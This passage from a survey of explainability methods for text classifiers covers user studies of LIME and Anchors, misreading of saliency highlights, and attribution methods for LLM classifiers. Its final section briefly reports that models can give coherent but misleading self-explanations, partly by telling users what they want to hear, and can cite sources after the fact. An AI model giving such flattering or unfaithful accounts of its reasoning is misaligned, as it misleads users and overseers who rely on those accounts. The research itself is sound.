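The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests in person and gave 2,166 responses. One classifier judged excerpts from film reviews, and the other predicted income from tabular records. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the classifier's labels for edited inputs,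 first without explanations of the originals and then with them.

Besides LIME and Anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three methods of their own. The prototype method is a separate network that classifies a text by finding the most similar known example, which it shows to the user. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that flips the label. The third method combines the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Average accuracy before the explanations was 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for income records.

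| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME on income records is the only clear improvement in the table, and even that could be luck. Its p-value is 0.014, and if none of the ten effects were real, at least one would look this strong about 13% of the time. The study also doesn't establish that LIME works on tabular data but not on text, because the two effects differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

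When the results are grouped by type of test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 ± 8.6 points. Anchors changed counterfactual predictions by 5.7 ± 7.9 points and forward predictions by 0.9 ± 10.5 points.

One failure shows why an anchor may not help with an edited text. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was {bittersweet}. The edited version began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events", and the classifier labelled it negative. The anchor only describes texts that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no reason to expect either label for the edited version. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, so its weights didn't indicate that the edits would flip the label either. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after people saw the explanations. The example also shows a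 weakness of the test, since no real reviewer would write "devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend such inputs by arguing that the classifier must handle them somehow.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. For reviews, LIME averaged 4.8 and Anchors 3.9. But the ratings did not reliably indicate whether a student would predict the edited text correctly. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. So asking users which explanations they find helpful is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them predict the classifier.

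### Editing instead of predicting

Students in that study said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this difficulty by alternating two training reviews with one test review. They also let participants edit each review and watch the classifier's confidence change. The classifiers separated fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with only about 60% for people.

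The 173 crowdworkers first guessed the classifier's label for each review, then edited the review to try to flip the label without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw highlights while editing in training, but not in the test. Two groups saw explanations from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. These are the results for BERT, in per cent.

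| Explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped in training | Labels flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Scores from the linear imitation | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, with word lists | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people flip labels while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test. The word lists had a lasting effect, raising the share of flipped labels by 18.7 percentage points (interval 10.8 to 26.6).

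With LIME, participants made 67% of their first substitutions among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, so they were not ignoring the highlights. But editing those words lowered the classifier's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation.

The explanation that most helped people fool BERT came from a separate linear model trained to imitate it. The linear model gave the same label as BERT on 88% of a large set of extra reviews, so its words were a good guide to BERT's general behaviour, though not necessarily to how BERT treated any particular review. People who saw these words were still no better at guessing BERT's labels. Knowing some words that push towards "fake" is enough to edit a review, but predicting its label requires weighing all of its words together.

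Arora and colleagues also ran a test in which they showed people a linear classifier's coefficients, which are as faithful as an explanation can be. The share of correct guesses rose only from 53.1% to 54.5%, well within the margin of error.

### How readers misread highlights

People can also misjudge the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews with words shaded in red, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model. The shading was random, so only its strength should have affected the answers.

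The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but several irrelevant factors also mattered. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences and words with strongly positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings. Readers seem to have confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a full stop a middling rating despite its red shading because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. This confusion is a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts such as "Posting" and "Host".

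The effect of word length appeared again in a German study of fact-checking and in a third study that used real scores from integrated gradients. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed this effect.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar test with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. With random scores, a strongly highlighted "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly highlighted neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. None of these participants had to predict a label, so we can't tell from these studies how much misreading contributes to poor predictions.

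### Better decisions, or more agreement?

Many users want a classifier's advice to help them give the right answer themselves, and do not need to predict its output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. With its advice, they were more accurate than either they or the AI had been alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed one of the tasks, which used questions from a law school admission test. Explanations had improved people's decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

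More agreement with a classifier can be mistaken for better understanding of it. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, anything that makes the person defer to it more often will raise their accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. The review *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a group of studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, and in all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people. None of the human-AI teams in those studies did better than the AI alone.

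*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. For sentiment, the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already judge for themselves. The paper attributes the difference to how much useful information the explanations added. That is plausible, but people are poor at spotting deceptive reviews, so deferring more to the AI would also help them more there than on sentiment.

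The review suggests that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that people solving mazes accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers when it highlighted its route than when it described the route in writing. Anyone can see whether a highlighted route runs into a wall, but a traveller can't check whether a hotel review is fake by seeing "My family" highlighted in it.

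Some recent work measures preference rather than prediction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 online shoppers judged whether highlighted words or short written explanations of why a review was fake or genuine were clearer, more trustworthy and more convincing. The paper reports that the written explanations were of high quality. ChatGPT wrote them to imitate the reasoning that shoppers had described in interviews, not to reproduce a classifier's logic. ChatGPT had labelled every review in the study correctly, so the study could not show whether a convincing explanation would lead people to accept a wrong label.

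### Language models in place of readers

User studies are expensive, so some researchers replace the human reader with a language model. Sun does this, citing earlier evidence that the model's scores correlate with how useful people find explanations.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested LIME's word scores, written justifications and lists of the concepts a classifier had learned. They measured how well four language models predicted the classifier's outputs with and without these explanations. For three of the four, the explanations improved predictions only slightly. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task description and the label names predicted more than 70% of the outputs, although half of the test items were the classifier's mistakes. The language model was solving the task itself and happened to make many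 of the same mistakes. Hiding the label names created another problem, because the explanation that helped most was then one that simply revealed them.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model to predict another model's answers to questions about a passage. Naming the most important token changed the predictor's accuracy by between −1.1 and 0.6 points, while quoting the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. The answering model's own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points. One model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18 points for the other two models, so most of the benefit came from help with the question, not from information about the particular model.

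### Why are the results so mixed?

Small samples partly explain these results. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,500 independent predictions in each group. Hase and Bansal had between 181 and 320 text responses per method. Comparing the same person before and after helps, but their intervals still include a gain of 10 points from anchors. Arora and colleagues' interval for LIME runs from −5.5 to 5.4, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

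Task difficulty also matters. People already know which words make a film review positive, so highlighting those words teaches them little. Poché and colleagues found the clearest gains on the hardest task, distinguishing similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. But difficulty can't be the only factor, because explanations did not help with the fake-review classifiers, which people could barely predict.

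The design of the test can also raise people's accuracy. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted the labels of beer reviews and news articles better from explanations based on concepts than from ones based on single words. However, they inferred each label from an explanation of the same text, which may have revealed the label. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by testing people on different texts from the ones they explained.

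The most convincing reason is that an explanation of one prediction contains little information about other texts. A rule about "bittersweet" applies to almost no other review, and 16 such rules would leave most new reviews uncovered. This fits the success of Arora and colleagues' word lists, which summarised thousands of predictions. It doesn't explain why people failed with the linear classifier's true coefficients, which apply to every review. They probably failed because they couldn't remember hundreds of weights and add them up while reading.

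## Do the methods work on large language models used as classifiers?

A developer can now build a text classifier by writing a prompt. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) prompted Llama and Mistral, two families of open language models, with an instruction to act as sentiment classifiers and answer only "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a review. For Llama, they also added the markers that open the assistant's turn, because without them the model might not have started its output with the label.

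The input to such a classifier includes the instructions and any worked examples in the prompt. An explanation method can either score these words too or hold them fixed. If it holds them fixed, it explains the model together with that prompt, so an anchor such as {not, bad} may fail when someone rewords the instructions.

Access is often limited as well. A vendor's interface gives no gradients and may return only text, which is enough for Anchors but not for occlusion scores. Every query costs money, so LIME's default of 5,000 queries is expensive.

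Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) note that a different random seed can produce a different output, which changes what the method is explaining. For Anchors, this randomness also limits precision. If a model labels an unchanged review positive only 93% of the time, even a rule that keeps every word fixed has a precision of 0.93, and no anchor can reach the usual threshold of 0.95. Always taking the most probable label avoids most of this problem.

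### Reusing earlier anchors

Anchors is slow on a large model because it has to run the model on many altered texts. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces this work by starting from rules found for earlier texts. The original search builds a rule one word at a time, and MAnchors stores an intermediate rule with a precision of at least 0.8. This rule is shorter and more general than the finished anchor, so it is more likely to be useful for another text.

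When a new text arrives, MAnchors looks for the most similar text in its memory. If none is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search and stores the new intermediate rule. Otherwise it adapts the stored rule in two steps:

1. It replaces each word in the rule with the closest word in the new text, as measured by a version of BERT. If the stored rule was {best} and the new text is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot", the adapted rule might be {nice}.
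2. It adds words from the new text, as the original search does, until the rule passes the precision threshold.

The first step can bring in useless words. Suppose MAnchors has stored {not, bad} from "The food is not bad" and the new text is "The food is bad". The published algorithm compares the texts, not their labels, so it could retrieve this rule. "Bad" would match itself, but "not" would match the closest word, perhaps "is". Under random deletion, {is, bad} would have perfect precision, although "is" has no effect on the toy classifier. MAnchors therefore takes a few samples after the first step and drops words that contribute little.

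Yu and colleagues tested the method on 2,100 film-review sentences with Llama 3 8B as the classifier. The average time per explanation fell from 513 seconds to 59, a speed-up of 8.74 times, and the number of samples fell by 87%. Explaining all 2,100 sentences would take about 34 hours instead of 300. On the same task, the speed-up was only 1.69 times for a random forest, which runs much faster than Llama.

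| Classifier and task | Speed-up | Fewer samples | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 8.74 | 87% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B, film reviews (SST-2) | 4.56 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-2B, news topics | 2.91 | 66% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Precision stayed nearly the same, as expected, because MAnchors tests each final rule on new samples. But the rules became longer for Llama, where the average anchor grew from 4.34 words to 5.39. Yu and colleagues accepted some loss when they chose the settings that gave the largest speed-up while keeping the average change in coverage below 10% and in length below 25%. They call the changes for Gemma modest, but its coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13.

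The gains also depend on having many similar texts to explain. The memory starts empty, and Yu and colleagues found that filling it took up to 100 inputs per category. A developer who wants to explain one surprising prediction gains nothing unless someone has already filled the memory.

The paper gives the tolerated chance of error, δ, as 0.6 and describes this as Anchors' default. By the paper's definition, that would require only 40% confidence that a rule's precision is at least 0.95. The original Anchors paper used 0.05 and Alibi uses 0.1, so 0.6 may be a misprint and needs checking before anyone relies on the guarantee.

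### Exact rules for retrieved documents

Many language-model systems look up documents and add them to the prompt before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, explain such answers with rules about whole documents. The user supplies a test that each answer either passes or fails, such as "recommends an ineffective treatment". There are two types of rule:

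- A retention rule names documents that guarantee the result whenever the prompt includes them, whichever of the others it includes.
- An omission rule names documents that guarantee the result whenever the prompt leaves them out.

These rules must hold for every combination of the retrieved documents, whereas an anchor must hold for only 95% of them. If we treat the words of "The food is not bad" as documents, {not, bad} is a retention rule for the positive label. It is also an omission rule for the same label, because the toy classifier labels a text positive whenever it contains neither word. An anchor would show only the first of these facts.

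The search starts with all the documents and removes them one at a time. If a combination fails the test, none of its subsets can be a retention rule, so the program skips them. For the toy sentence, it finds the retention rule after 10 runs instead of 32.

The number of combinations still doubles with each document, and Rorseth and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten documents. They tested GPT-5 Mini on questions that each require two documents, mixed with irrelevant ones. With ten documents, finding all the retention rules took about 500 of the 1,024 possible runs. A model that answered only from the documents would need 258. GPT-5 Mini needed more because it often answered correctly without both required documents, so more combinations passed the test and the program could skip fewer. For larger collections, Rorseth and colleagues suggest merging documents into groups, finding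 which groups matter and then splitting those.

They also compared the rules for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the rules that the dataset implies. They found nearly all the expected retention rules, along with many unexpected ones. Nearly all the omission rules they found were expected, but many expected ones were missing. Some questions had faulty data, and the models sometimes guessed from their training, despite instructions to answer "N/A" if the documents were not enough. An unexpected rule can therefore be correct, since a rule that omits a document describes the model accurately if the model gives the right answer without it.

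When a model's answers can vary between runs, a rule is "exact" only for the answers the program collected. The program normally collects one answer per combination, so another run could break the rule. In this study, however, taking a majority vote over up to ten answers hardly changed the results.

Asking the model to cite its sources would take much less computation, but *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) warns of post-rationalisation, in which a model produces an answer first and then finds a source to support it. A retention rule avoids this problem because it is based on the model's output when documents are missing. The method also lets the user choose which parts of the prompt to vary, so a developer could apply it to the worked examples in a classification prompt.

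### Scoring the prompt for one output token

At every step, a generative model gives a logit to each token in its vocabulary, rather than having a separate output for each label. To explain a positive label, an attribution method can use the logit of the token "Positive", or that logit minus the logit of "Negative", as f(x) in the usual formulas.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use probabilities instead. Their score for a prompt token is

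log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token in that context. These probabilities are easy to obtain when the model runs locally. The method has the same weakness as input marginalisation, which gives predictable words scores near zero. If the model assigns "not" a probability of 90% in its position, the denominator is at least 0.9 times the numerator, so the score for "not" cannot exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, even if removing "not" would reverse the label.

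Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients and attention. For each layer, token i's score is

Hᵢ = ReLU( Σ over c of w_c λᵢ v_ic )

Here v_ic is entry c of the token's value vector, λᵢ measures the attention the token receives, and w_c is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to entry c of the attention layer's output. Suppose a token's value vector is (3, 2), its attention measure is 0.5, and the gradients are 2 and −1. Its score is 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. If the gradients were −2 and 1, the same calculation would give −2, which ReLU would turn into zero. Grad-ELLM therefore can't show that a word counted against the label. It adds the scores over a chosen number of layers and takes about 0.3 seconds per film review with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6.5 seconds for integrated gradients.

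### Comparing methods that keep different amounts of text

Researchers have compared such methods using "soft" versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. If a token has a score of 0.7, the soft sufficiency test keeps its embedding with probability 0.7 and otherwise replaces it with zeros. The soft comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability 0.3. Both then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

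Huang and Chan noticed that a method with higher scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, and so may do better whether or not it has found the right words. On long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the following:

| Scores from | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
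| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing, which blanks out each token's representation in turn, kept a tenth as many words as random scores did. Random scores did better than every real method except Grad-ELLM.

The corrected tests, π-Soft-NS for sufficiency and π-Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes a target π. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The rankings are the same, but the first method keeps 0.9 words on average and the second keeps 1.2. For a target of 0.6, α is 0.5 for the first method, which turns its scores into 0.9 and 0.3, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeated the tests for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve.

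Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM had the best comprehensiveness for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while no method was clearly best on sufficiency. But Grad-ELLM's lead in comprehensiveness was only 0.520 to 0.517 for one model, and for the other it depended entirely on a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT (a relative of gradient times input) all did better. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines based on which number did best on these same tests, an advantage the other methods did not have.

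The correction removes a source of unfairness, but it does not make the tests reliable. On short film reviews, random scores had the best comprehensiveness for one model and the second best for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods rank their top words wrongly.

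### Do the rankings agree on film reviews?

Huang and Chan repeated the tests on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The results for film reviews are:

| Llama 3.1 70B | Sufficiency, long reviews | Sufficiency, short reviews | Comprehensiveness, long reviews | Comprehensiveness, short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.735 | 0.676 | 0.211 | 0.334 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.745 | 0.684 | 0.185 | 0.312 |
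| Grad-ELLM | 0.715 | 0.659 | 0.207 | 0.323 |
| Gradient | 0.704 | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.280 |
| Gradient × input | 0.698 | 0.630 | 0.170 | 0.266 |
| Random | 0.707 | 0.595 | 0.182 | 0.308 |

Plain attention beat Grad-ELLM in all four columns, and both gradient methods were worse than random in three.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different test. Its method, LTP, starts with the vector the model uses to compute the chosen token's logit and passes it backward through the network. A prompt token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that arrives there. Like AttnLRP, LTP follows both the attention weights and the content they carry, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

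To test the scores, Jantsch and colleagues replaced embeddings in the review with zeros and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured the probability of the correct label after removing the top-scoring words, and again after keeping only those words. These are the areas under the resulting curves for long film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Top words removed (lower is better) | Only top words kept (higher is better) | Difference |
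|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 |
| Attention, last layer | 79.7 | 91.6 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 |
| Gradient × input | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Random | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.1 |

In both studies, attention and integrated gradients do better than the simpler gradient methods on long reviews with these Llama models. This ranking does not hold for every model, since DeepLIFT and gradient times input had the best comprehensiveness on the same kind of review for one of Huang and Chan's two smaller models. LTP's large lead is promising, but it comes from a comparison by LTP's own developers.

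Neither study checked the token scores against a rule that the model was known to follow. A developer can do this fairly easily by prompting the model to label a text by whether it contains two chosen words, confirming that the model follows this instruction, and seeing which methods find those words.

### When the model reasons before giving the label

If a model writes out its reasoning before the label, the words of the review can affect the label both directly and through that reasoning. An attribution method that scores only the direct effect can miss most of a word's influence.

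*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that adds up the prompt's direct influence on the label and its indirect influence through the tokens generated before the label. For each generated token, CAGE uses an ordinary attribution method to score all the tokens before it. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the label and adds the products.

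Suppose a model reads "not bad", writes "praise" and then gives the label "positive". CAGE might start with these scores:

| Generated token | From "not" | From "bad" | From "praise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "praise" | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| "positive" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

The token "bad" has three times as much direct influence as "not". When we include the path through "praise", "not" gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.53 and "bad" gets 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.47. If A is the table of scores, with a row and a column for every token, the matrix A(I − A)⁻¹ gives these totals for all tokens.

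Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with added sentences that said only "Unrelated sentence." A good explanation should spread its scores over the relevant sentences and give none to the others. Across four models and five attribution methods, CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. It also did better in every comparison in tests that deleted sentences from the prompt, though some of those differences were tiny.

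This is good evidence that ignoring the generated text loses information, at least in tasks where each step uses the previous one. None of the tasks was text classification, where a model may need no intermediate steps. When the model generates only one token, CAGE gives the same result as ordinary attribution.

CAGE's assumptions also limit what its scores mean. Removing negative scores hides any word that counted against the label. The scores from the prompt always add up to 1, even if the model would have given the same label to any review. Walker and Ewetz found that relaxing either assumption made the explanations worse. They describe the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a picture of the network's computation.

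The generated reasoning may also have little effect on the label. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how a model's predicted answer changes as it writes, and cites earlier results suggesting that many reasoning tokens do not directly influence the decision. For models such as Qwen3-14B, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) computes attributions only for reasoning that improves on an immediate answer, so its results for those models do not cover cases where the reasoning did not help.

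Someone with only black-box access can measure the combined effect of both routes by deleting a word, letting the model write new reasoning and recording the label. Because the reasoning varies from run to run, the test needs several runs with the word and several without it.

### Asking the model which words mattered

Asking the model which words led to its label takes much less computation. But the answer is also generated text, and it may name words that would seem important to any reader, such as "awful" in a film review, even if something else determined the label.

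*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such self-explanations are faithful, partly because models can give coherent but misleading reasons, for example because they tend to tell users what they want to hear. The paper also argues that removal tests are a poor way to check self-explanations and that a single run is not definitive evidence, because the model's answers vary. Removal tests can underrate a correct answer, as comprehensiveness did with the pair "not" and "bad" in the toy classifier.

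Another approach is to compare the model's own explanation with the output of an attribution method. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does this for three open models that predict outcomes such as bankruptcy from financial records. It calculates SHAP values with and without a request for an explanation in the prompt. This is a sensible precaution because the request is part of the input and could change the prediction. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP in a similar way and calls the comparison a direct audit of faithfulness. That is too strong, because SHAP scores can also mislead, so a disagreement doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

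*NeuroFaith* (2025) lists the concepts mentioned in a model's self-explanation and tests whether the model's internal representations of them are important for the prediction. For one news article, both concepts, "sport event" and "athletic competition", were important. For a legal text, two of three were, so the explanation scored 0.67.

A model's account of how it chose its important words is also a self-report, so asking for one does not solve the problem. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. When asked how they found edits that would change the decision, two models said they first changed the field with the highest importance score. The paper acknowledges that its measurements of the explanations don't reveal how a model arrived at its scores.

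*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to train models to explain their predictions more faithfully. It uses an attribution method to find the most influential word in each text, then trains the model to name that word, to hide it, or to write an altered text that would change the prediction. For "I hate waking up early", the model would learn to name "hate". The paper calls its training examples "pseudo-faithful", which is fair because they are only as good as the attribution method that produced them. If that method overlooked a shortcut, the model would learn to leave it out of its explanations too.
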